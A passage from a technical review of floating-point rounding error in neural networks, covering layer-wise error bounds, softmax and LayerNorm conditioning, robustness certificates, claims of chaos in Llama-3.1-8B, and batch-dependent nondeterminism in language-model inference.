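Width may explain some of the rest, since the standard 18-layer design is wider than most small networks for CIFAR-10. When Summers and Dinneen widened the 14-layer network from an eighth of its normal width to eight times its normal width, the standard deviation after one-bit changes fell from 0.66 to 0.11 points. Accuracy probably also rose, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of width either.

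Kwok and colleagues compared networks with similar numbers of parameters and similar accuracy, about 89%. An 8-layer network with twice the width was more stable than the 20-layer one, although the table seems to suggest that deeper networks are more stable. Sun and colleagues' theory likewise predicts that instabilities arise more easily in networks with more layers. But the 8-layer network's stability could come from its greater width or its smaller depth. None of these experiments varied depth while holding both width and accuracy fixed, and the deepest network trained from scratch in any of them had 56 layers.

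## Bounding the rounding error of a whole network layer by layer

Rounding also affects a network after training. A trained network runs faster and uses less memory in lower precision, so engineers want to know beforehand how large the error in its output will be. Numerical analysts try to answer this by bounding the rounding error introduced at each layer and tracking it through to the output.

### The error recursion

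Let e_ℓ be the length of the forward error after layer ℓ. The layer receives an input with an error of length e_{ℓ−1} and enlarges it by at most its gain g_ℓ. Its own arithmetic then adds a rounding error of length r_ℓ, so

e_ℓ ≤ g_ℓ e_{ℓ−1} + r_ℓ

Substituting the same inequality for each earlier layer gives

e_L ≤ r_L + g_L r_{L−1} + g_L g_{L−1} r_{L−2} + …

If each of the L layers has gain g and adds an error r, the sum is r(g^L − 1)/(g − 1). This sum grows exponentially with depth when g is above 1, equals rL and so grows linearly when g is 1, and never exceeds r/(1 − g) when g is below 1.

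The table applies this to 50 layers. The signal has length 1 throughout, and each layer adds an error of one unit roundoff.

| Gain per layer | Errors accumulated, in units of u | Bound in float32 | Bound in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.039 |
| 1 | 50 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 1,164 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 76 | 5.0 × 10⁶ |

A bound above 1 allows an error larger than the signal, so it gives no useful information about the output. At a gain of 1.1, the bound guarantees about four correct digits in float32 but none in bfloat16.

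The recursion assumes that every error points in the most stretched direction at every layer, which rarely happens. It also tracks the absolute error. If the signal grows by the same factor of 1.1 per layer, the relative error after 50 layers is only 50u. This is why the hundred-layer network from the first section kept its accuracy at the input (1, 1).

### Rounding inside one layer

A real layer makes far more than one rounding error. Each of its outputs is a sum of n products w_i x_i, and the standard worst-case bound on the error of that sum is about

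nu × Σ|w_i x_i|

When the terms partly cancel, the error is larger relative to the result. For 1,000 terms with random signs, Σ|w_i x_i| is typically about 20 times the size of the sum, so the bound on the relative error is about 1.2 × 10⁻³ in float32. The underlying lemma requires nu < 1, so in bfloat16 it does not apply to sums of 256 or more terms.

Most processors avoid this problem by multiplying bfloat16 numbers but adding the products in float32. Budzinskiy and colleagues model this by giving the inputs and the running total separate precisions. For 1,000 terms, the factor in front of Σ|w_i x_i| becomes about 7.9 × 10⁻³, and more than 99% of it comes from rounding the inputs to bfloat16.

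The worst case also requires all the rounding errors to push the sum in the same direction. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, treat them instead as random numbers with mean zero that do not depend on earlier errors. The errors then partly cancel, as in a random walk, and λ√n replaces n in the bound. For a single sum, this holds with probability at least

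1 − 2exp(−λ²/2)

The assumption holds exactly for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the result correct on average. The assumption can fail badly for ordinary rounding. For example, in the bfloat16 sum that stopped growing at 5.0625, every rounding error after that point had the same sign.

Beuzeville and colleagues set λ = 1 in their experiments, for which the formula gives a negative probability and therefore no guarantee. One of their networks has about 897,000 weights, and λ must be about 6.2 for the bound to hold for all of them with 99% probability. At this value, the probabilistic bound for a layer with 500 inputs is 3.6 times smaller than the deterministic one, compared with 22 times smaller at λ = 1.

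A third bound doesn't grow with n. If the weights have mean zero, the running total stays small, and so do its rounding errors. For normally distributed weights, Beuzeville and colleagues estimate that a constant of about 2.5 replaces the factor n. They assume that no weight exceeds two standard deviations in magnitude, although about 5% of normally distributed numbers do.

### Backward error of a network

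Since changing the input alone may not reproduce a network's computed output, Beuzeville and colleagues let the weights change too. Their backward error is the smallest ε for which changing every weight and every input entry by at most a fraction ε makes the computed output exactly right. They prove that the computed output always equals the exact output of a network with slightly different weights, provided that no activation is completely flat at the computed point. The relative change in a layer's weights is at most about

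(n + c/κ_φ) u

Here c is the activation's own rounding error in units of u, and κ_φ = |zφ′(z)/φ(z)| is the activation's relative condition number at input z.

The second term can be very large. For tanh at z = 5, κ_φ is about 0.0009, so with c = 2, the value Beuzeville and colleagues found for tanh on their system, the term is about 2,200. Tanh is so flat there that only a large change in its input can account for a tiny error in its output. They therefore recommend higher precision for saturated activations. The large backward error is harmless for that layer's output, however, because multiplying it by κ_φ gives an error of about 2u.

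To test the bounds, they ran networks in float32 and compared the results with float64. Finding the true backward error of a classifier is as hard as finding the best adversarial attack on it, so they used a linear approximation. For one random tanh layer with only positive weights, the √n bound matched the measured backward error almost exactly. For weights with mean zero, the √n bound was too large, and the constant bound was closer.

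The same was true of two small networks trained to recognise items of clothing in images. The paper plots the gaps without stating ratios, but the bounds differ from one another by known factors. Ignoring the activations, they are 500u, 22u and 2.5u for a layer with 500 inputs, so the deterministic bound is at least 200 times too high wherever the constant one holds.

The comparison is inherently somewhat pessimistic, because in a network with 897,000 weights and ten outputs, many different weight changes would produce the same output error, and the backward error is the size of the smallest one.

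The trained convolutional network had a backward error about ten times lower than the fully connected one, but a similar forward error. Its condition number was therefore about ten times higher.

### What rounding keeps training from finding

Rounding also limits which functions training can reach. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, whose number can grow exponentially with depth. Many proofs that deep networks can approximate smooth functions efficiently rely on this growth. In 2022, Clemens Karner, Vladimir Kazeev and Philipp Petersen studied gradient descent with gradients computed in floating-point arithmetic. Under assumptions they consider realistic, they proved that training is very unlikely to maintain a network whose number of pieces grows faster than linearly with depth.

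A standard example shows how fragile these networks are. The layer

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. Stacking 25 copies gives a zigzag with 2²⁵, or about 34 million, pieces. But each copy has a gain of 2 and uses up one binary digit of its input. After 25 layers, float32 returns exactly 0 for every stored number between ½ and 1.

This example concerns running the network, while the theorem is about training, where gradient errors disturb the finely tuned weights that such a zigzag needs. The theorem means that the networks in those proofs are a poor guide to what gradient descent finds in practice, not that trained networks perform badly.

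### Softmax and attention

In a transformer, attention gives each token a score y_i for every token it can draw on. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

z_i = exp(y_i) / Σ exp(y_j)

and the output is the average of the tokens' value vectors with these weights.

Softmax depends on differences between scores, so it is ill-conditioned when the scores are large and close together. For two equal scores of size y, the formulas of Budzinskiy and colleagues give a relative condition number of y. Suppose the exact scores are 100.24 and 100.26, which give weights of 49.5% and 50.5%. Rounding the scores to bfloat16 gives 100 and 100.5, which changes the weights to 37.8% and 62.2%.

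Softmax does not amplify absolute errors in the scores. If no score changes by more than a small δ, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most about δ. When one weight is close to 1, softmax even shrinks these errors, because small changes in the scores leave that weight close to 1.

Softmax implementations first subtract the largest score from every score, because exp(100) is too large for float32. Budzinskiy and colleagues show that this subtraction makes the result at most four times more sensitive.

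The sum in the denominator has one term per token, so the usual worst-case bound grows with the length of the text. For a million tokens in float32, it is about 0.06. But in trained language models, most terms are so small that adding them leaves the stored total unchanged, so they cause no further rounding. If only 100 of the million terms matter and the rest are tiny enough, the bound falls to about 140u, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. The smaller bound requires the total to become large early in the sum. Many attention heads in trained models meet this condition because they give most of their weight to the first few tokens.

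Budzinskiy and colleagues derive a bound on the gain of attention as a whole that is also independent of text length. This bound grows with the square of the largest token vector's size, whereas an earlier one grew exponentially with that square.

### Normalisation with one very large entry

Trained language models often produce vectors with one entry far larger than the rest. This affects LayerNorm differently from RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries without first subtracting their mean.

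If one entry of a 1,600-entry vector is 1 and the others are 0.025, the mean is about 0.0256. LayerNorm subtracts this mean from every entry, which leaves only about −0.0006 for each small entry and enlarges its relative error. Measured entry by entry, LayerNorm's condition number is about 82 for this vector, while RMSNorm's is at most 2 for any vector.

The ranking reverses if we measure errors against the largest entry of the vector, with a condition number of about 2 for LayerNorm and about 20 for RMSNorm. Neither is better conditioned in general, but the rounding errors from computing RMSNorm are always small relative to each output. For LayerNorm, the bound on these errors can grow with the square root of the vector's length.

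### From sublayers to a whole transformer

Budzinskiy and colleagues put these results into the error recursion for a Pre-LN transformer. The skip path passes an error on unchanged, and the branch adds its own amplified copy. Normalisation divides the branch's input by the size of the residual stream, so a larger stream means a smaller gain. If the stream's length grows at least like m^p after m sublayers, the gain of sublayer m is at most about

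1 + χ/m^p

where χ depends on the width of the network and the size of its weights. The table shows how much an error made at the start can grow over 100 sublayers if χ is 1.

| Growth of the residual stream | Largest gain of sublayer m | Largest total growth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Like √m | 1 + 1/√m | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| Like m | 1 + 1/m | 101 |

A growing stream thus limits the error for the same reason that it limited the sensitivity of Labatie's residual networks.

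In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model with 48 layers, χ was much larger than 1, and Budzinskiy and colleagues call the resulting worst-case bound "practically vacuous". They also measured the actual error by comparing float32 with float64 on 100 texts of 1,024 tokens. With random weights, the error grew more slowly than an exponential, as predicted, and much more slowly than the bound. With trained weights, it grew exponentially, though slowly, whereas the theory had predicted growth as a power of the depth. This mismatch may be because the theory assumes that weights have the same size in every layer.

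The theory did better at predicting the effect of scaling the weights. Multiplying the last weight matrix of every branch by a constant should enlarge the residual stream and its error by the same factor, leaving the relative error unchanged. This held for random weights, and for the trained model except between factors of 2 and 5, where the residual stream began to behave differently.

### Estimating which layers are at risk

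An estimate might show which inputs or layers are risky even if it can't serve as a guarantee. Baek gives each layer a score for the errors that attention, LayerNorm and its other operations are likely to introduce. The method multiplies each score by 1 + ρ for every later layer and adds up the results. Here ρ is the estimated gain of the residual branch.

Baek tested the estimate only on GPT-2, in bfloat16 and float16, with texts of three lengths and three random seeds. In each of the 18 runs, Baek compared the estimate with the measured difference from float32 on 96 passages. The average correlation was 0.37, so the estimate accounted for only about 15% of the variation between passages. Without the factors for later layers, the correlation fell to 0.21, so following errors through the network does improve the estimate.

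To check the estimate's ranking of layers, Baek switched one layer at a time back to float32 and measured how much the error fell. On average, the estimate identified about half of the three most important layers. Random guessing would identify a quarter of them in the 12-layer version of GPT-2.

Baek also used the scores during training to decide where to increase ε, a small constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance before taking the square root. With the same number of interventions, choosing layers at random gave a worst-case error of 8.5 × 10⁻³, and Baek's method gave 3.1 × 10⁻³. The average final error barely changed (1.24 × 10⁻³ against 1.28 × 10⁻³), and the experiment used only three seeds. Increasing ε also slightly changes the function the network computes in exact arithmetic, so it does more than reduce rounding error.

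### Recomputing only the sensitive scores

Error analysis can also show which individual numbers need more precision. Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, first compute all attention scores in low precision. They then recompute a score y_j in float32 if

2z_j(1 − z_j)|y_j| > τ

where z_j is its softmax weight and τ is a threshold. This is the score's contribution to the condition number of softmax. With τ = 0.1, the two scores near 100 in the earlier example each give about 50, so the method recomputes both. A score of 100 with a weight of one in a million gives 0.0002 and stays as it is.

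On GPT-2 XL, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the next-token predictions with those of a float32 model.

| Scores recomputed | Reduction in divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 12-fold |
| 1.6% | 83-fold |
| 7.6% | 385-fold |

Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen scores had no effect, and choosing the scores whose own sums involved the most cancellation did not help either. An error's effect depends on both its initial size and how strongly the next operation amplifies it, which is the g_ℓ in the recursion.

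With 0.9% of the scores recomputed, bfloat16 sums came as close to float32 as sums with three more binary digits throughout. (The paper puts the average cost at 8.9 stored digits per score, but that figure assumes that the method recomputes 8.3% of them. At 0.9% it would be about 7.2.)

Budzinskiy and colleagues simulated the low precision in software because they know of no current processor that supports the low-precision sums the method needs to be fast. They report no running times. The method also needs all the softmax weights at once, which FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention, avoids storing. A simpler rule that does not need the complete sum was almost as accurate.

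### Robustness certificates

Robustness certification requires a guarantee. A certificate states that changing an input by less than a radius ε cannot alter the class that a network assigns to it. A common method computes a Lipschitz constant K, an upper limit on how fast the gap between the top class's score and any other class's score can change with the input. If the gap is larger than Kε, no change within the radius can close it.

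The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates in three image classifiers, using a certifier that makes no rounding errors. In float32, Murray found pairs of images that a network classified differently despite a certificate, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray found no false certificates among the test images at the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. In float16, false certificates reached radii of 9 × 10⁻³.

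A malicious designer can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the handwritten-digit classifier and subtracted its effect again in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but float32 numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the signal's digits. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

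A larger K cannot fix this, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray bounds the rounding error separately, layer by layer, for every input within the radius. If rounding can shift the gap by at most D, a computed gap larger than Kε + 2D is enough, since the error can affect both the original input and the changed one.

The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate found in the search and took milliseconds per input. It certified slightly fewer images on most models and noticeably fewer on CIFAR-10, where using measurements from a float64 run recovered most of the lost certifications.

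This bound is also a worst case, but it works here because it only has to be small compared with the gap between classes. The networks are small, their training kept the Lipschitz constant low, and float32 errors are so tiny that the bound can overestimate them many times over and still be small enough. GPT-2 XL has 96 sublayers with large worst-case gains, so the same approach guarantees nothing there even in float32. In bfloat16, the table for 50 layers shows that even a gain of 1.1 is too large. For large language models in low precision, error analysis is currently more useful for deciding where to use higher precision than for guaranteeing an output.

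## Llama-3.1-8B under perturbations near machine precision

Worst-case bounds guarantee little for a large language model, but researchers can measure its sensitivity directly by changing an input slightly and comparing the outputs. Islam and colleagues did this with changes down to 10⁻¹⁰ and below, and concluded that language models behave chaotically. Their measurements show that rounding determines how a model responds to changes this small, which is a weaker claim than that the model is chaotic.

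Llama-3.1-8B represents each input token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. Islam and colleagues added εv to an embedding x, where v is a vector of length 1 and ε sets the size of the change, and recorded how far the last hidden state moved. The model calculates its scores for the next token from this hidden state. They repeated some measurements on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The prompts came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

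### The smallest singular value

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the two largest singular values of the Jacobian were 615.3 and 386.9. The fiftieth was 31.1, and the last was about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Taken at face value, these numbers give a matrix condition number κ of about 2 × 10¹¹.

The smallest singular value is probably rounding error. In float32, the error bound from Netlib, roughly u times σmax, is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, or 12,000 times the reported σmin. Islam and colleagues presumably computed the Jacobian in float32, since they used it for their main experiments and mention float64 and bfloat16 only for repeated perturbation tests.

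Random errors alone would produce a similar number. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent random errors with a σmax of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ typically has a σmin of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The measurement therefore shows only that κ is roughly 10⁷ or more. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studies four other language models, avoids this problem by keeping only the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian, since the rest may be noisy.

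The true κ could be far larger than 10¹¹. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 text samples. The typical κ of a single layer was about 10⁶ in the first five layers, 10² to 10³ in the middle and 10⁵ to 10⁶ in the last twelve. Multiplying the layers' values gives an upper bound above 10¹²⁰ for the whole network, which is too large to be informative.

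The product of all the layer Jacobians had an effective rank of only 6.7 out of a possible 4,096. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the total squared gain. The model therefore responds strongly to a few kinds of small change in an embedding and only weakly to the rest. The large κ mostly reflects the information lost in those weak directions.

The σmax of 615.3 is an absolute gain. Computing the relative condition number would also require the norms of the embedding and the last hidden state, which Islam and colleagues do not report.

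### Three regimes

In exact arithmetic, the ratio

D(ε) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

settles at the gain in direction v as ε shrinks. In floating-point arithmetic it does not, and Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

For the smallest ε, no bit of the last hidden state changes. Float32 numbers near 0.01 are about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to one of them has no effect. A change of length 10⁻¹⁰ spread evenly over 4,096 entries is only 1.6 × 10⁻¹² per entry, which is too small to alter float32 entries above about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

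Once ε is large enough to change a stored number, the change affects how later operations round, and the two runs soon make different rounding errors throughout the network. The final difference then depends mainly on the usual size of these errors. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, differences grew similarly from layer to layer whether v was a strong singular direction, a weak one, a single coordinate or a random direction.

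For larger ε, the true response exceeds the rounding errors. At ε = 0.1, the size of the response broadly followed the order of the singular values.

A simple model reproduces all three regimes. It assumes that changes shorter than 9 × 10⁻¹¹ disappear and that longer ones cause a rounding difference of length 10⁻⁴, perpendicular to the true response. The ratio D(ε) is then:

| ε | D(ε) if the true gain is 615.3 | D(ε) if the true gain is 31.1 |
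|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10,019 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 623 | 105 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 615 | 31 |

Islam and colleagues report condition numbers above 10⁶. The model gives the same figure without any unusual sensitivity, because it divides a fixed rounding difference by a very small ε. A smaller ε that still changed a stored number would give a larger ratio.

The effect is well known in numerical analysis. *Do You Trust Derivatives or Differences?* (Moré and Wild, 2012) analysed how the accuracy of difference estimates depends on noise in the computed function. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) measured the effect in float64 with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model. As the step h shrank, the error of the estimated derivative first fell in proportion to h², but once h was below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, the error grew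 in proportion to 1/h.

Averaging over slightly shifted inputs cancels much of the rounding difference, so it corrected the inflated estimate for Llama described in the first section.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, found a similar transition in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model running in float16. In the middle layers, the difference between two runs was almost exactly proportional to the initial change (fitted exponent 0.993). For very small initial changes, the difference stopped shrinking at about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, the gap between neighbouring float16 numbers from 0.5 to 1.

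### Plateaus and jumps

Islam and colleagues also increased ε in many tiny steps. The output stayed constant over long stretches and occasionally jumped. For each step, they divided the movement of the last hidden state by the step size. They also recorded the largest drift, meaning the greatest distance from the starting output, and the logit margin, the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens. The table summarises 100 prompts per dataset for Llama and 10 for GPT-OSS.

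| Model and dataset | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Largest drift | Mean margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, AdvBench | 0 | 6.8 × 10⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| GPT-OSS, TruthfulQA | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 3.8 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0 | 8.8 × 10⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 0.535 | 0.504 |

The median is zero because most steps fall on a plateau. With equal steps, the mean ratio is the total distance the output moves divided by the length of the sweep. A single jump of 10⁻⁴ therefore gives a mean of 10⁶ in a sweep of length 10⁻¹⁰, but only 100 in a sweep of length 10⁻⁶.

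The drifts better indicate the practical effect, and they are small. The logit margin was unchanged in its first four digits in three of the four rows and fell by about 6% in the fourth. The drifts are still larger than the exact function would produce. With a gain of 615.3, an input change must be at least 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to move the output by 10⁻⁴, and the smallest changes in these experiments were far below that.

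The length of the first plateau barely depended on the direction. Islam and colleagues searched along all 4,096 singular directions for the largest change that left Llama's last hidden state identical. This change averaged 9.0 × 10⁻¹¹, with a standard deviation of 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹, and the plateau was no shorter along the direction with a gain of 615.3 than along the one with the lowest gain.

They argue that this contradicts classical conditioning theory. But that theory describes the response of the exact function, while the end of the first plateau depends largely on when the embedding's stored numbers change. The changes that leave every stored entry the same form a box, with one pair of sides per entry. Any plane through a box cuts out a polygon, and a polygon is what Islam and colleagues found when they mapped the plateau in the plane of the two strongest directions. (They describe its width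 as varying by four orders of magnitude, but their measurements, 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, differ by a factor of four.)

### Decisions near a constructed tie

A tiny change to the last hidden state can change the chosen token only if the top two token scores are almost equal. So Islam and colleagues altered the embedding for "The capital of France is" until the top two scores nearly tied. They then moved the embedding by up to 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions, in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded the chosen token at each of about 40,000 grid points.

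A smooth function would typically divide this small square with a nearly straight line, so at most about 0.5% of neighbouring points would have different winners. In the three planes tested, 15–16% did, and the winners formed 779 to 866 separate regions. Independent coin flips would give 50%, so neighbouring points still agreed much more often than chance, as expected if many of them lay on the same plateau.

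The map mostly shows rounding errors, which explain the fragments. If the gain near the tie is similar to the gain for the original prompt, the exact function moves the last hidden state by at most 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ within the square. The largest drifts in the sweeps were at least ten times that size.

Islam and colleagues call the pattern fractal, but they used only one grid spacing, so they could not test whether it repeats at smaller scales. They also created the near-tie deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often near-ties occur in ordinary use. Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026) show in *Induced Numerical Instability* that one can find inputs that enlarge numerical errors in multimodal models, which accept images as well as text.

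### Whether one pass can be chaotic

In dynamics, a bounded deterministic system is chaotic if tiny differences grow exponentially on average as it repeatedly applies the same rule, which means its Lyapunov exponent is positive. But a language model applies each layer only once when it reads a prompt and scores the next token.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) notes that a forward pass has only 6 to about 100 steps, each with its own weights, so one can calculate an average growth rate but not the long-run limit that defines a Lyapunov exponent. For Llama's 32 layers and a σmax of 615.3, the average is ln(615.3)/32 ≈ 0.20 per layer, or about 22% growth.

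Farid measured the same quantity in two small Pythia models at several stages of training. In the 12-layer model, training made the individual layers much more expansive, but the average rate for the whole network rose only from 0.45 to 0.58 per layer. The final rate gives a total gain of about 1,000. If every layer had stretched the same direction, the total gain would have exceeded 10¹³.

Fernando and Guitchounts also found almost no alignment between the directions that one layer of Llama stretches most and those that the next layer amplifies most. Together, the layers therefore amplify far less than the product of their separate gains would allow, as with unrelated residual branches.

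Several of Islam and colleagues' findings hold whether or not the behavior is called "chaos". At very small scales, the computed output is a step function of the input, and its steps bear little relation to the singular values. When the top two candidates for the next token have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine which one is selected.

Higher precision makes the steps much smaller but does not remove them. They still appeared when the sweeps were repeated in float64. If rounding errors scale with the unit roundoff u, a drift of 10⁻⁴ in float32 becomes about 2 × 10⁻¹³ in float64, which could affect only an extremely close tie.

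Their evidence does not support the claims that tiny perturbations grow exponentially or that the model has condition numbers above 10⁶. They also suggest that rounding explains failure rates of 23–31% in systems of cooperating AI agents, but they did not test any such system.

### Feeding the output back

Generating text applies a model repeatedly, because each chosen token becomes part of the next input. Jaca and colleagues slightly changed a prompt's embeddings and compared the texts their model generated from the original and changed versions. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. In about 90% of cases, the two texts were identical at first, and the difference in hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged.

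The small difference persisted because the model kept attending to the altered prompt. When Jaca and colleagues limited attention to a window of recent tokens, the texts never diverged at some intermediate window sizes, because the altered prompt left the window before it could change a generated token.

Jaca and colleagues could not estimate a reliable Lyapunov exponent because the difference jumps when a token changes. Jones avoided the jumps by feeding back a continuous vector. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one embedding x and calculates a probability for every next token. The average of all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, then replaces x. The prompt and input length stay the same, so the loop applies the same function at every step.

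When the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the derivative of one step is

(1/T) Σ_p J

where J is the Jacobian of the network up to its last hidden state, T is the sampling temperature, and Σ_p is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings under the current probabilities. At a high enough temperature, 1/T is so small that every loop settles at the same point. At a very low temperature, one token usually takes nearly all the probability, so Σ_p almost vanishes. Jones found chaos between these extremes, interspersed with loops that repeat a short text such as "is it is it".

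A loop can have a large gain in a single step without being chaotic. In one set of loops, the average logarithm of σmax for a single step was typically 2.98 in chaotic loops and 2.57 in periodic ones. Even the periodic loops could thus stretch some direction about 13-fold in a typical step, but later steps shrank the result. The median Lyapunov exponent of the chaotic loops was only 0.30. In a sample of 24 loops, single-step gain gave the correct sign of the exponent in 13 cases, and gain over blocks of 16 steps gave it in 22.

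Jones estimated the exponents by following two copies of a loop that started 10⁻⁶ apart and resetting them to that distance after every step. If the starting distance is smaller than the rounding noise, this method can falsely indicate chaos. In Jones's simple model of the error, noise of relative size 6 × 10⁻⁸ and a starting distance of 10⁻¹⁰ give an apparent exponent of 6.7, even if real differences shrink. A true exponent does not depend on the starting distance. Exponents computed from exact derivatives agreed with Jones's estimates to within 0.0041 in 448 sampled cases.

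Jones then ran each loop twice from the same starting point, changing only how the GPU grouped it with other requests, which can change the rounding. The table counts the float64 loops whose two runs differed by more than 1% of the vector's length.

| Model | Chaotic loops that separated | Periodic loops that separated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
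| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In the smallest model, the chaotic loops separated at about the time expected from their exponents. With an exponent of 0.36, for example, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 10⁻² in about 90 steps. When Jones kept the matrix shapes the same, the two runs were identical to the last bit in all 448 cases.

Llama-3.1-8B formed both chaotic and stable loops without any change to its weights, so chaos is a property of the loop and its settings, including the temperature. In bfloat16, rounding errors were so large that even most periodic loops separated within one or two steps, so separation alone is not evidence of chaos.

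Some reasoning methods feed averaged embeddings back in a similar way, although their context grows. Jones tested one of these methods, Soft Thinking, with three reasoning models on school mathematics problems. Grouping the requests differently changed 14.5% to 28.9% of the answers, but almost all of these changes occurred when a model reached its length limit. When a model finished within the limits in both runs, only 3 of 480 answers changed.

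## The same language model on different processors

A language model with greedy decoding makes no random choices, yet the same prompt can produce different text on a different processor, or on the same processor when it is busier. Rounding alone causes these differences in ordinary use, whereas the changes to Llama's embeddings were artificial.

### Batch size and the order of addition

The programs that run a language model normally fix the order of their additions in advance. In a test reported in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), multiplying the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit. The article rejects the popular explanation that a language model's outputs vary between runs because the GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and therefore add up their numbers differently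 each time.

But that order depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. With many requests, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With few requests, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. A server's load changes constantly, so the order of addition can differ each time the same prompt is run. Changing the type or number of GPUs can also change the order.

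Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Because processors usually add in float32, adding in a different order changes each sum very little. The software then rounds the result to 16 bits before the next operation. Suppose two orders give sums just above 1 that differ by 10⁻⁶. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers there are about 0.0078 apart, so the two sums usually round to the same number. In about one case in 7,800, they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and end up 0.0078 apart. A vector of 4,096 such numbers has about a 40% chance of containing at least one difference this large, and a model performs hundreds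 of operations for every token.

### When two tokens nearly tie

A small difference in the scores changes the text only if the logit margin is small. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) states that a rival token overtakes the leader exactly when the change in its score exceeds the change in the leader's by more than the original gap between them.

In one comparison on the same GPU, switching between bfloat16 and float16 typically moved each score in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by about 0.026. If two scores move independently, the gap between them changes by about √2 × 0.026, or 0.037. A change of that size could reverse the order of two scores that are 0.01 apart, but not two that are 5 apart.

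On 100 school mathematics problems, 59 of TinyLlama's answers differed between the two formats. In 30 of these, the top two scores were exactly equal in bfloat16 at the step where the texts first differed. In the answers that stayed the same, the median margin between the top two scores at comparable steps was about 5.9. The numerical error accumulated in the layers was about the same in both groups, so the margin largely determined which answers changed.

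*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from bfloat16. In one run, the model assigned a probability of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have". In another, it assigned 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have". The first pair corresponds to a score gap of 0.125, which is the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. The second pair is practically a tie. If the scores were in that range, a single rounding step could account for the change between runs.

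Once one token differs, the two answers usually diverge. Long answers are more likely to change because they contain more tokens for which the model's top two choices are nearly tied. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a 750-token answer would change 53% of the time.

### Effects on accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues ran four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in twelve settings covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these settings, in percentage points, for two of the models on two sets of mathematics problems.

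| Model and test | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
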